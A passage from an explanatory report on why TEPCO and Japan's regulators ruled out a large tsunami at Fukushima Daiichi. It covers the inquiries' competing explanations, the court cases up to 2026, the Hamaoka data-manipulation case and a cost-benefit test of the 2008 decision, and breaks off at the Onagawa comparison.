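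NISA also lacked independence. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose energy agency promoted nuclear power, and the government planned to extend the lives of about 20 ageing reactors. Kyodo News' *IAEA experts point to tsunami risks, regulatory body independence* (2011) reported that an IAEA team that visited in 2011 stressed the need for an independent regulator. Parliament's investigators accused the regulators and TEPCO's management of deliberately postponing decisions, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012).

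The Investigation Committee describes a reason regulators could have held back even without pressure from TEPCO. When citizens sued to have reactor permits withdrawn, the government argued in court that the existing rules made plants safe enough. Making protection against severe accidents compulsory would have implied that those rules were inadequate. The committee presents this as a likely reason such protection remained voluntary. The same worry could have discouraged NISA from announcing that a licensed plant might flood, though the committee does not make that claim.

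But NISA was sometimes willing to cause TEPCO trouble. After the 2007 earthquake, the ministry and NISA made the utilities redo their geological surveys and analyses, at considerable cost. Those demands were easy to justify because the earthquake had just damaged a plant and television had shown the damage. Demanding action on a large tsunami was much harder to justify, because the evidence for it was a simulation and some sand under rice fields.

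The documents most directly support the lack of a deadline as an explanation. TEPCO's revised plan of December 2008 gave no date for the final report, and NISA accepted this. The July 2009 conclusion set no date either, and the Investigation Committee criticised NISA for "simply waiting" for the utilities' reports. Work that did have a date was finished on time. TEPCO delivered its first interim report on shaking in March 2008, as planned, and the ageing review finished in time for Unit 1's fortieth anniversary.

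A deadline might not have saved the plant. If NISA had given TEPCO one year in July 2009, TEPCO would have answered eight months before the tsunami, leaving enough time to install watertight doors or spare batteries but not to build a breakwater. TEPCO might also have answered with the 6.1 metres calculated by the JSCE method, and NISA would then have needed the expertise to reject that figure and the independence to do so publicly.

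## How did the investigations explain the exclusion?

TEPCO and NISA had still not resolved the question of a large tsunami when one arrived. Over the next decade, several groups tried to explain why. They largely agree on the dates and tsunami heights but not on the cause, and each cause calls for a different remedy. Better engineering could fix a faulty method, for example, but a regulator that depends on the industry would have to be replaced.

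### Who investigated, and with what evidence

The cabinet set up the government's Investigation Committee (ICANPS) on 24 May 2011, about ten weeks after the accident, to find the causes and recommend policy. Yotaro Hatamura, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, led the committee, which reported in December 2011 and July 2012. The committee admitted in *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the closing chapter of its final report, that it could not explain everything, partly because radiation had kept it from inspecting the reactors.

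Japan's parliament, the Diet, created its own commission by law, the first in the country's constitutional history. Its ten members included a seismologist, a former prosecutor and a business leader from Okuma, a town beside the plant. The commission could demand documents, and it held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. It published its findings in July 2012 as *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*.

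A group of private citizens led by Yoichi Funabashi, a former newspaper editor, published a report in February 2012 that concentrated on how the government and TEPCO had handled the crisis. Ten years later, their successors, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), returned to the subject with evidence that the earlier inquiries did not have, including court testimony by TEPCO's tsunami engineers and records from the prosecutors' investigation. The journalist Okuyama describes what this evidence adds in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of the follow-up report.

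TEPCO also investigated itself. A team under the old management published its report in June 2012. After the government took a majority stake in the company, new management issued the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013).

Three reviews came from outside Japan. The IAEA, which had access to data from the Japanese government and TEPCO, published its account in 2015. Acton and Hibbs compared Japanese practice with that of other countries and questioned Japanese officials and executives. Synolakis and Kânoğlu checked TEPCO's calculations.

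| Review | Main explanation for the tsunami judgment |
| --- | --- |
| ICANPS, 2011–2012 | Poor preparation for tsunamis and severe accidents, in organisations whose parts did not share information |
| Private investigation, 2012 | Private companies carried out a state policy, so each side could pass responsibility to the other |
| National Diet of Japan, 2012 | Collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO |
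| TEPCO, June 2012 | Nobody could have imagined such a tsunami |
| TEPCO, March 2013 | The company had failed to prepare |
| Acton and Hibbs, 2012 | Japan lagged behind international practice |
| IAEA, 2015 | A widespread assumption that such an accident could not happen |
| Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015 | The wrong design earthquake, poor simulations and weak regulation |
| Okuyama, ten-year follow-up | Managers overruled their tsunami engineers without scientific grounds |

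### A faulty method

Synolakis and Kânoğlu put the most weight on the engineering. They argue that the best practice for a nuclear plant is to assume that the largest earthquake inferred from the record could happen anywhere along the coast. They find it inconceivable that plants so close together had different design earthquakes.

Acton and Hibbs are more cautious. They conclude that TEPCO "might" have predicted the scale of the disaster if it had followed international practice, and they explicitly reject "would". Their caution seems right about the 2011 earthquake itself. In January 2011, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion was still forecasting a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, with a 99 percent chance within 30 years.

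The method explains much of what happened between 2002 and 2007, but much less of what happened afterward. According to Okuyama, TEPCO's tsunami engineers decided around December 2007 to adopt the view in the long-term evaluation, and by the following spring they had the 15.7-metre result. From then on, TEPCO's managers had both that result and the method's, and they chose between them.

### The belief that a severe accident could not happen

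In the IAEA's 2015 report, Director General Yukiya Amano wrote that a major factor in the accident was the assumption that Japanese plants were so safe that an accident of this size was unthinkable. Operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it.

Acton and Hibbs saw this belief reflected in the rules. The 1990 safety guideline required a plant to cope with a "short-term" loss of alternating current, and a senior executive told them that the industry read this as 30 minutes or less. Another said that the industry expected to regain grid power within about half an hour because the grid was so reliable. That expectation was reasonable for an ordinary fault but not for an earthquake or tsunami that damaged the grid and the plant together.

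Japanese utilities also face unlimited liability for a nuclear accident, apparently because the plant owners asked for it to show local people how confident they were. Unlimited liability should make a company more careful, but only if its managers think an accident could happen.

The commission of the National Diet of Japan found, however, that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could black out the plant, and that a wave above the JSCE estimate could damage a core by wrecking the seawater pumps. They therefore accepted what a large tsunami would do but discounted the chance of one. A general faith in nuclear safety helps explain why they asked for so little evidence before discounting it, but not why TEPCO's managers dismissed a specific calculation from their own staff.

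### Specialists who did not talk to each other

The court testimony gives the most detailed account of that decision. According to Okuyama, reactor engineers held most of the important posts in TEPCO's nuclear division, and the tsunami specialists were civil engineers with less influence. They seem to have had only two chances to discuss the tsunami risk with Muto, the deputy chief nuclear officer. Their group manager, Toshiaki Sakai, encouraged his staff to take up smoking so they could talk to senior people in the smoking room.

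Makoto Takao, who worked under Sakai, told engineers from other groups in March 2008 to expect a tsunami of 12 to 13 metres. Yoshida, the head of the department, heard about this and remarked to Sakai that the figure was considerably higher than previous ones. Sakai apparently took the remark as disapproval and told Takao to brief the manager earlier next time.

The engineers had expected a different decision at the July 2008 meeting. Takao testified that he "lost heart" when Muto decided to consult JSCE and leave the design height unchanged. His colleague Toshimichi Kaneto testified that there was technically "no material to overturn" the government's forecast, so he expected JSCE's study to confirm that a large tsunami was possible. Sakai saw the decision as buying time.

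TEPCO said its employees had thought the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate unrealistic, but this was true of the managers and not of the engineers who had done the work. Yoshida told the government's investigators that academics could call an earthquake possible as much as they liked, but this was not enough to design a plant on. He also described himself as almost an amateur in the field. His deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that he had felt uncomfortable with the figure, and admitted that the managers had no particular scientific grounds for setting the engineers' judgment aside.

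The engineers tried again in July 2009 and proposed a team from several departments to work out how to protect the plant. They knew about seawalls but needed colleagues who knew about reactors. When the manager responsible for the earthquake design of components asked Sakai whether he could really give busy manufacturers a problem with no fixed water level, Sakai agreed that he could not.

The water level was missing because the managers had sent that question to JSCE a year earlier, so their decision to wait became a reason for doing nothing else. But Sakai accepted the missing number as a bigger obstacle than it was. The 2006 study group had simply assumed a flood depth, and TEPCO could have asked its electrical engineers what would survive a flood that deep.

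Okuyama compares the episode with the night before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986, when managers at a rocket manufacturer overruled engineers who opposed a launch in cold weather. He accepts that managers may weigh engineers' advice against cost and other concerns, but argues that they have to understand the advice first and that TEPCO's managers gave no sign that they did.

The comparison is slightly inexact, because the Challenger engineers opposed a launch planned for the next morning, whereas Kaneto thought that TEPCO would build its defences eventually, perhaps a little late. The TEPCO engineers testified about ten years after the events, when they had an interest in appearing to have been right. Still, internal documents and emails from 2008 and 2009 support the main points of their testimony, and Yamashita's admission went against his own interest.

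### Dependence, lawsuits and the fear of a shutdown

The commission of the National Diet of Japan concluded that the regulators' lack of expertise led to "regulatory capture", in which the industry they supervised came to steer them. Its best evidence is that NISA told the utilities they did not need to consider a long station blackout, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. NISA then asked the utilities to write the justification for this. It did not respond to several requests for the evidence, and the commission had to use its legal powers to get it.

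This is strong evidence that the regulator let the industry write its own exemption. It concerns blackouts rather than wave height, but protection against a long blackout would also have made a large tsunami less dangerous.

Acton and Hibbs describe how people moved between the nuclear industry and its regulators. Senior officials took jobs at utilities, a practice called *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"). Industry specialists also went to work for NISA's technical support body, a less well-known practice called *amaagari* ("ascent to heaven"). A regulator needs people who know the industry, but someone on loan from a utility may hesitate to criticise it. Some officials claimed that NISA had no authority to impose tsunami standards, while some executives insisted that it did.

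According to the Diet's commission, TEPCO also had its own reasons to resist. TEPCO judged the risk of a tsunami by whether that risk would lead to a shutdown or weaken the company in lawsuits. As Synolakis and Kânoğlu recount, it had already been through shutdowns in 2002, when a scandal over 29 falsified maintenance documents forced it to take 17 reactors offline temporarily and its top executives resigned.

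Motives are hard to prove, but TEPCO admitted to some of these motives. In October 2012 its internal reform team acknowledged that staff had feared that announcing new measures against severe accidents might alarm people living near the plants, encourage opponents of nuclear power and lead to a shutdown until the work was finished.

Events shortly before the accident also fit this explanation. In February 2011 an examiner at NISA told Takao that the agency might issue an instruction, depending on what was in the new edition of the government's forecast. When Muto heard this, he asked Takao to keep in touch with NISA at every level. At the science ministry's meeting on 3 March, TEPCO's staff asked for a change to the draft, which could be read to mean that earthquakes like the one in 869 had recurred. Okuyama reports that a revised draft of 8 March added a sentence that there was too little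 data to tell whether they had.

The new sentence was scientifically defensible, but a company with an interest in the result had obtained it in a private meeting, an opportunity none of the coastal towns had.

### Science, judgment or conflict of interest

The reviews differ most on how much weight to give each cause. TEPCO's 2012 report attributed the failure to the science. The IAEA and ICANPS stressed judgment and preparation, while the Diet's commission stressed conflict of interest. Synolakis and Kânoğlu blamed both bad engineering and bad regulation, and called the Diet's report possibly the most realistic of the official ones.

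The explanations also tend to reflect the investigators' expertise. Synolakis and Kânoğlu complain that none of the national and international agencies analysed TEPCO's simulations from before the accident. They point out that the United States National Research Council's panel on the accident had 21 members but no tsunami expert, and that its 366-page report had one and a half pages on tsunami hazards. Their own paper has the opposite bias, with far more about wave models than about meetings at TEPCO.

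In 2009 TEPCO gave NISA its estimated heights for the tsunami of 869 but held back the 15.7-metre result. Managers who honestly thought that figure was unsound could have presented it with their objections. TEPCO might answer that the calculation was only a trial with a borrowed wave source model, but the models of the 869 tsunami were also unsettled, and it had shared those results. The wish to avoid an awkward instruction explains why TEPCO treated the results differently, while weakness in the science does not.

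Judgment and conflict of interest are therefore hard to separate. The science was uncertain enough to support either decision for a while, and the company's interests favoured the one that required no construction. The people at the July 2008 meeting could have chosen it without being dishonest.

The Diet's commission and Okuyama also disagree about the role of individuals. The commission concluded that the root causes were organisational and regulatory, rather than a matter of anyone's competence. In his preface, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "Made in Japan". He blamed habits such as obedience and a reluctance to question authority, and thought other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same.

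The cultural explanation is too broad. Takao and his colleagues were Japanese employees of the same company, and they questioned the decision. A neighbouring Japanese utility had built its Onagawa plant much higher above the sea. Culture may explain why the engineers gave way after they lost the argument, but not why some people saw the danger and others did not.

The investigations also disagreed about how much of the accident the tsunami judgment explains. The commission of the National Diet of Japan thought that the earthquake might have caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, and accused TEPCO of blaming the tsunami because it was less foreseeable than the earthquake. The IAEA later found that the earthquake had not damaged the main safety features, which is evidence against such a leak.

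ICANPS criticised the operators for shutting down one cooling system at Unit 3 before they had another ready, which left the reactor without water for more than six hours. Acton and Hibbs think it unfair to put much blame on people who were working in the dark, without instruments or proper training. The Diet's commission agreed that, given the poor preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events once all power was lost. That puts most of the responsibility on decisions made before 2011.

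### TEPCO's changing account

In June 2012 TEPCO concluded that its employees had "never imagined" such an earthquake and tsunami and could not have done so. Takafumi Anegawa, a nuclear engineer whom the company had called back from its electric vehicle department, thought TEPCO could never run a reactor again if it showed no more remorse than this. He began a second account on his own initiative.

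Okuyama describes fierce opposition from the company's corporate affairs and planning departments, which argued that admitting to a partly man-made disaster would "sell out" former managers who might face lawsuits. Anegawa's team won, and the reform plan of March 2013 became official policy. But the plan did not mention the engineers' proposals of 2008 and 2009 or their rejection, even though prosecutors were then collecting evidence about them. The public learned of them only from the trials and lawsuits of 2017 to 2019.

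TEPCO had publicly admitted that it failed to prepare, but it defended its conduct in court. In 2017 it maintained in a shareholders' lawsuit that its tsunami measures had been "appropriate" given what was known at the time, and in 2019 it told a court hearing evacuees' claims that its actions had been reasonable. These positions may be compatible, since a company can regret a decision without having broken the law. But engineers elsewhere who want to learn from the case need to know which account TEPCO believes.

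### The new regulator and the 2013 rules

The Diet's commission had warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not be enough. In September 2012 the government abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA is under the Environment Ministry instead of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. It later absorbed JNES, which gave it more in-house technical staff.

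The NRA's new rules took effect in July 2013. For tsunamis, they require an operator to do the following:

- Set a design-basis tsunami from the latest knowledge, allow for uncertainty, and make it larger than any past tsunami that written records or deposits around the site suggest.
- Consider landslides and other causes, alone or in combination with earthquakes.
- Keep the design-basis tsunami away from safety equipment, through higher ground or through seawalls and watertight doors that meet the strictest class of earthquake resistance.
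- Prepare for severe accidents, including a long loss of power, which had previously been voluntary.

The rules also apply to existing reactors, which cannot restart until the NRA approves them. This may be the most important change, because a utility now loses money every month that a hazard stays unresolved, whereas delay under NISA's review cost TEPCO nothing.

The rules still require someone to judge which earthquakes the latest knowledge supports, as someone once had to judge which tsunamis were "appropriately postulated". The requirement to exceed past tsunamis would not have been enough at Fukushima Daiichi, because the nearby evidence before 2011 pointed to only a few metres of water. An adequate height would still have depended on including the disputed tsunami source in the trench.

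### Hamaoka and the problem of biased inputs

The Hamaoka plant is on the Pacific coast of central Japan, near the Nankai Trough. Its owner, Chubu Electric Power, shut it down in May 2011 at the prime minister's request and decided to build an 18-metre seawall. Government and industry experts told Acton and Hibbs that political pressure had led to the decision to build the wall, and that nobody had first worked out a design-basis tsunami for the site. Chubu later asked the NRA to approve a restart, which required new calculations of how strongly the ground could shake.

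In January 2026 Chubu disclosed that it had manipulated those calculations. These simulations contain a random element, so each run gives a slightly different ground motion. Chubu had told the NRA that it made 20 runs and used the one closest to their average. In fact it had made many sets of 20 and chosen among them. Later it picked the motion it wanted, then selected the other 19 so that this one was closest to the average.

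Suppose, for example, that single runs scatter by 20 percent around the true average. The average of 20 runs then scatters by about 4.5 percent (20 divided by the square root of 20), so the procedure is sound when a company follows it. But the lowest of 100 such averages will typically be about 11 percent too low. If the company picks the motion first and builds the set around it, the error can be even larger, and the set it submits will look normal.

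The NRA suspended its review of the plant. Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026) reported the resignations that followed in September, while the government was trying to revive nuclear power.

The new system only partly passed this test. The NRA acted much more firmly than NISA had in 2009, and the reactors were not running, so the false figures had not yet put anyone in danger. But the NRA learned of the manipulation from a tip-off in 2025, after its reviewers had broadly accepted the ground motion derived from those calculations. Without the tip, they might well have approved a plant based on false figures.

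The case also differs from Fukushima in what regulators could check. JSCE had published its regions and maximum magnitudes, so any outsider could see that it had placed no tsunami source in the trench off Fukushima. At Hamaoka the stated method was sound, but the bias was in runs that the NRA never saw. The 2013 rules may have increased the temptation to bias the results, because a utility that loses money while it waits benefits from milder hazard estimates and no longer from delay.

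A reviewer who reads only the final submission cannot detect this kind of selection. To catch it, the NRA would have to demand every run, including the discarded ones, or repeat some of the calculations itself. NISA had the same weakness when it accepted TEPCO's tsunami heights without checking the simulations behind them.

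## Could it have been foreseen, or is that hindsight?

The investigators could explain why TEPCO ruled out a large tsunami without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. Evacuees, shareholders and a citizens' panel took that question to court, and from 2017 Japanese judges gave answers that seem to contradict one another. Much of the conflict arises because the judges were answering different questions.

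### The case that nobody could have foreseen it

The 2011 earthquake was far larger than anything researchers had modelled for the Japan Trench. TEPCO stressed in 2012 that the fault had slipped by more than 50 metres in places and that several regions had moved together. At magnitude 9.0, the earthquake released about 16 times (10^(1.5 × 0.8)) as much energy as the magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the long-term evaluation. The government body that issued the evaluation had not foreseen such an earthquake either.

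The evaluation itself was also open to doubt. In the Supreme Court's decision of 5 March 2025, which ended the only criminal case, the judges summarised the reasons that the Tokyo High Court had given for not relying on it:

- The committee had treated the whole trench as one zone because it could not rule out a tsunami earthquake in any part of it. The judges saw this as weaker than positive evidence that one could happen off Fukushima.
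- The committee had rated its own confidence in the zone and the probability as "somewhat low".
- Researchers in general were not ready to accept that earthquakes like that of 1896 could happen off Fukushima.
- The authorities responsible for disaster planning had not adopted the forecast.
- The JSCE method divided the sea floor on entirely different principles, so combining it with the forecast could not show that a tsunami above 10 metres was a realistic possibility.

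The last reason is the weakest. TEPCO's engineers took the earthquake from the forecast and used JSCE's procedure only to calculate the wave, whose physics doesn't depend on who chose the earthquake. Justice Koichi Kusano, who agreed with the acquittal in a separate opinion, described the 2008 calculation as a correct application of the method to the forecast.

The other reasons are stronger. "We cannot rule it out" is weak grounds for building a very expensive wall, and a manager who saw other public bodies ignoring the forecast had some reason to doubt it.

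### The case that TEPCO could have foreseen it

TEPCO's own calculation had put water above the 10-metre ground with an earthquake of about the size in the forecast.

The lawyers who prosecuted TEPCO's executives accused them of failing to foresee a tsunami above 10 metres, and the judges treated that as the main issue. The acquittals therefore did not depend on how unexpected the 2011 earthquake was. TEPCO may be right that nobody had foreseen a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, but for the plant, the earthquake's magnitude mattered much less than the tsunami's height.

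TEPCO's defenders can correctly reply that a simulation shows what an earthquake would do, not how likely it is. The remaining disagreement is over how likely the earthquake had to be before TEPCO had to act, which depends on what acting would have involved.

### The criminal trial and the question of a shutdown

Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but a panel of ordinary citizens forced a trial in 2015, as TRT World reported. The defendants were Tsunehisa Katsumata, TEPCO's former chairman, and the former vice-presidents Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. They were charged with professional negligence. The charge covered 44 deaths caused by the evacuation, most of them among hospital patients, and injuries to 13 people in the hydrogen explosions.

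The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019. The prosecuting lawyers appealed, and the Tokyo High Court rejected the appeal in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of the other two in March 2025.

The prosecuting lawyers argued that TEPCO's executives should have stopped the reactors until a seawall and other defences were finished. They never claimed that this work could have been completed before March 2011. The High Court therefore asked whether the danger was foreseeable enough to require a shutdown. It reasoned that a drastic measure requires strong foresight, and that stopping a nuclear plant is drastic for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity.

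The Supreme Court considered whether the High Court's reasoning was unreasonable, without reweighing the evidence, and unanimously found that it was not. Masahide Maeda, an emeritus professor at Tokyo Metropolitan University, wrote in a 2025 commentary that the result was to be expected from earlier negligence cases.

The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a campaign group, objects in *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit* that the 2019 court considered only whether the reactors should have been halted and ignored other measures. This is largely right, but the High Court's reasoning went somewhat further. It found nothing before the earthquake that would have made the executives recognise a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 metres. It also found it understandable that Muto saw no need for immediate work outside the back-check.

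### The evacuees' claims against the state

Evacuees also sued the government for failing to use its powers over TEPCO. The industry minister could order a company to alter or stop using a plant that did not meet the technical standards. The evacuees had to show that the minister should have foreseen the danger and that an order would have prevented the accident.

Lower courts disagreed about whether the tsunami was foreseeable. Jiji Press' *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021) reported that the Maebashi District Court, the first to rule, had decided in March 2017 that it was, and had ordered the state and TEPCO to pay damages. In September 2020 the Sendai High Court also held the state liable. It reasoned that by the end of 2002 the minister could have had someone run a calculation from the forecast and foreseen a tsunami higher than the plant's ground. In January 2021 the Tokyo High Court decided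 the opposite, partly because the forecast did not fit the JSCE method.

The Supreme Court ruled on four of these suits on 17 June 2022. About 3,700 residents had brought them, according to AP. In the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022), the judges took the long-term evaluation as their premise and asked whether an order based on it would have prevented the accident. They concluded that it probably would not have, so the state owed nothing. One of the four judges, Miura, dissented.

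TRT World later described this as a finding that the tsunami was neither foreseeable nor preventable. But the court's official summary bases the decision only on prevention. The judges never decided whether the regulator had missed a foreseeable danger.

Later courts reasoned the same way. According to a Ministry of Justice summary, the Tokyo High Court ruled in January 2024 that the state was not liable whether or not the wave was foreseeable. The court also held that nobody could have foreseen a Jogan-type earthquake sending water over the 10-metre ground. TEPCO's Jogan results were slightly below that level.

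On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more group suits, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, an overview on nippon.com. The lower courts had ordered TEPCO to pay and cleared the government.

More rulings followed in the autumn:

- On 2 September the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of 221 evacuees, who had claimed 2.9 billion. It cleared the state because regulation would hardly have prevented the accident, as Xinhua (2026) reported.
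- On 16 October the Sendai High Court ruled on a suit by residents of Tsushima, a district of Namie that is still hard to return to. Four days later the plaintiffs met at the Diet to demand that TEPCO and the state clean up their home, according to the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata (2026).
- On 28 October the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay 63 million yen to 212 people, about 300,000 yen each, and rejected their claims against the state. SBS's *일본 법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마 원전 피해 주민 212명에 5억 원 배상* (2026) added that courts had kept clearing the state since 2022.

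Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for accident damage even if it was not at fault, so these payments do not show that TEPCO should have foreseen the tsunami.

### Thirteen trillion yen, awarded and cancelled

In a case brought by TEPCO's shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ruled on 13 July 2022 that the company's directors had failed in their duty to it. The court ordered former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen (95 billion dollars), according to Kyodo News' *Ex-TEPCO execs found liable for damages over Fukushima nuclear crisis* (2022). CNIC's *News Watch* names them as Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and the former president Masataka Shimizu.

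The court that made the award had acquitted three of these men in 2019 over largely the same events. According to CNIC, the two rulings reached opposite conclusions about whether the forecast was reliable enough to act on.

The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award on 6 June 2025 because it found that the executives could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami. It dismissed the shareholders' entire claim, which they had since raised to 23.4 trillion yen, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan.

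This reversal is better evidence for the executives than the acquittal, because the shareholders lost even though they did not have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. But the directors' legal duty is not the same as the duty to design a safe plant. A company can have a poor design basis without any director owing it damages.

### Why an acquittal does not show that the exclusion was sound

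The evidence a decision needs depends on the harm a mistake would do. A wrongful conviction can send an innocent person to prison, so in the criminal trial any reasonable doubt about the forecast helped the defendants. Civil suits for damages have a lower standard, but plaintiffs must still show that the defendant's failure caused their loss.

An engineer choosing a design basis has to decide whether protection is worth its cost, not prove that anyone did wrong. Doubt about the size of a hazard is usually a reason to add margin, so the C grade on the forecast could both help to acquit Muto and be a reason to protect the pumps.

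The High Court's principle leads to the same conclusion. If a shutdown requires strong foresight because it is so drastic, a spare set of batteries should require much less. The judges did not apply the principle to batteries because the prosecutors had based their case on a shutdown.

The judges also used other agencies' neglect of the forecast as evidence. That neglect helps explain what Muto believed, but an engineer could learn almost nothing about the earthquake from it.

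### Would protection have worked?

The 2022 ruling depended on comparing the tsunami that TEPCO calculated in 2008 with the one that came.

| | Calculated in 2008 | March 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude of the earthquake, on a scale based on its tsunami | about 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Deepest water near the main buildings | about 2.6 m | about 5.5 m |
| Where the sea came over the 10-metre ground | southeast | east and southeast |

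In the calculation, the water reached 15.7 metres at the south-eastern front of the site but stayed below ground level on the eastern front. A seawall designed for that wave might have protected only one side. The judges concluded that even with such a wall, the real tsunami would probably have sent a large amount of water onto the site. The industry association JAIF quotes them as saying that an accident "would still be a substantial possibility".

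This is a reasonable objection to a wall built exactly to the calculation, but TEPCO might not have built it that way. Its own figures for the water at the intakes went up to 10.2 metres, so an open eastern side would have had no margin. A wall of about 16 metres on every side would have been a little higher than most of the flooding in 2011, but it might still have failed because a wave rises when it hits a wall.

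The judges also assumed that any order would have led only to a wall, because Japanese practice before the accident was to keep water off the site. This seems too narrow, since TEPCO had sealed openings in its buildings in 2002 and the owner of the Tokai Daini plant, further south, had waterproofed buildings there.

Watertight doors might not have worked either. Still water 2.6 metres deep exerts a force of about 3 tonnes on a door 2 metres high and 1 metre wide with its bottom edge at ground level. At a depth of 5.5 metres, the force is about 9 tonnes. A door built for the calculated flood would therefore have needed almost a threefold margin, before counting the force of moving water and debris. The Tokyo High Court decided in January 2021 that waterproofing would not have prevented the accident.

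Putting equipment on the high ground behind the plant looks like a better precaution, because it would have stayed dry in either tsunami. The generator that survived at Unit 6 was also on higher ground. But a spare generator would have needed a safe connection to the reactors and its own switchgear on the hill, because flooded switchgear made two dry generators useless in 2011. It also would not have replaced the wrecked seawater pumps.

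Even partial protection could have helped. In Unit 3, batteries that stayed dry kept an emergency cooling system running for a while, which delayed the damage to the fuel. After the system stopped, the batteries were too low for the operators to restart it. Charged spare batteries might not have saved the reactor, but they would have given the operators more time to find another source of water.

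Justice Kusano described another way to prevent the disaster, one that did not depend on finishing construction in time. He thought TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 result to the government promptly, since it had to review its plants and had a calculation showing a serious flood. The minister could then have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against that tsunami. Each reactor had to stop for an inspection at least every 13 months, and Kusano reasoned that it could not have restarted until TEPCO complied.

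On his reasoning, if the government had issued an order by early February 2010, Units 1 to 4 would all have been shut down when the tsunami came. Fuel that has been out of use for months gives off much less heat, so losing power would have been far less dangerous. TEPCO received the result around April 2008, which would have left the government about 22 months to act.

Kusano cautioned that whether the government would have issued such an order promptly needs careful examination. NISA's failure to act on the Jogan estimate in 2009 is a reason to doubt that it would have. Still, Kusano's argument shows that prosecutors could have based a different case on TEPCO's silence, and no court has ruled on such a case.

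### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, after learning that it happened. People who look back at 2008 notice the 15.7-metre calculation and overlook the warnings about other hazards, such as the government's near-certain forecast of a smaller earthquake off Miyagi.

Companies also receive many warnings. If a company has 100 unproven warnings and each has a 1 percent chance of coming true, at least one probably will, and it will look obvious afterwards. A critic therefore has to show that TEPCO should have acted on the tsunami warning for reasons that were visible at the time.

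But hindsight can favour the defence too. The claim that nobody foresaw a magnitude 9.0 earthquake relies on knowledge from 2011 to establish what TEPCO needed to foresee in 2008. Muto and Yoshida had to decide about a possible earthquake of magnitude 8.2.

### A fair test of the 2008 decision

One way to remove hindsight is to imagine that no tsunami came and that an auditor in 2016 reviews the July 2008 meeting. The auditor knows the forecast and its low confidence grade, the 15.7-metre result, the height of the ground, the 2006 study of flooded plants and the mixed advice from experts, but not the Jogan calculations, which TEPCO made that December, or anything learned later.

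The auditor can then ask how likely an accident had to be for each measure to be worth its cost. This break-even probability is the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The table uses 50 billion yen for the breakwater, in line with TEPCO's rough estimate of several tens of billions, and an invented figure of 1 billion yen for doors and batteries. For the loss, it uses the 13 trillion yen awarded in 2022, and also a tenth of that because nobody in 2008 knew the full figure.

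| Measure | Break-even if the loss is 13 trillion yen | Break-even if the loss is 1.3 trillion yen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakwater, 50 billion yen | 0.4 percent | 4 percent |
| Doors and batteries, 1 billion yen | 0.008 percent | 0.08 percent |

If the plant had 20 more years to run, an earthquake that comes once in 530 years would have a 3.7 percent chance of happening before it closed. An engineer who gave the forecast a 32 percent chance of being right, as in the earlier calculation, would put the risk at about 1.2 percent. A sceptic who gave the forecast only a 5 percent chance would put the risk at just under 0.2 percent.

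The breakwater is therefore worth building for the first engineer only if the loss is large, and not for the sceptic at either size of loss. The doors and batteries pass all four comparisons. They still pass if the sceptic halves the estimated risk because some earthquakes would not flood the buildings and some doors would leak, though only just when the loss is small.

A shutdown is much harder to justify. Over the four years needed to build a breakwater, the first engineer would put the risk at about 0.24 percent. Multiplied by 13 trillion yen, that is an expected loss of about 31 billion yen. Replacing the whole plant's power for those four years would almost certainly have cost many times more. If we count only money, the courts were right that the evidence did not justify a shutdown, but TEPCO was still wrong to do nothing.

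The calculation leaves out a lot, including the evacuees' losses beyond what TEPCO would have to pay, which would strengthen the case for protection. The cheap measures could also have cost several times more than 1 billion yen, but the result would still hold, because the sceptic's risk is about 24 times the break-even level when the loss is 13 trillion yen.

The objection about the number of warnings is also much weaker here. TEPCO could have spent 1 billion yen responding to each of 50 such warnings for the price of one breakwater. Backup power also protects against every other cause of a blackout, so no one has to guess which warning will come true.

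Some people also leaned this way before the accident, including two of the experts TEPCO consulted in 2008 and the engineers who proposed a protection team in 2009. They may have been a minority, but hindsight cannot explain what they wrote and said at the time.

Reporting the 15.7-metre result to NISA would have cost almost nothing, so it needed hardly any probability to justify it.

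## What did other plants do differently, and which rule would have worked?

The tsunami of March 2011 also hit three other nuclear plants on Japan's Pacific coast, and the sea had already flooded plants in France and India. The owners of the Japanese plants had much the same evidence as TEPCO, so comparing those plants shows which ways of deciding helped and where a plant was lucky.

### Onagawa

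Tohoku Electric Power's Onagawa plant was the closest to the earthquake. Its tide gauge recorded a wave of about 13 metres, roughly as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi, but all three reactors shut down safely.

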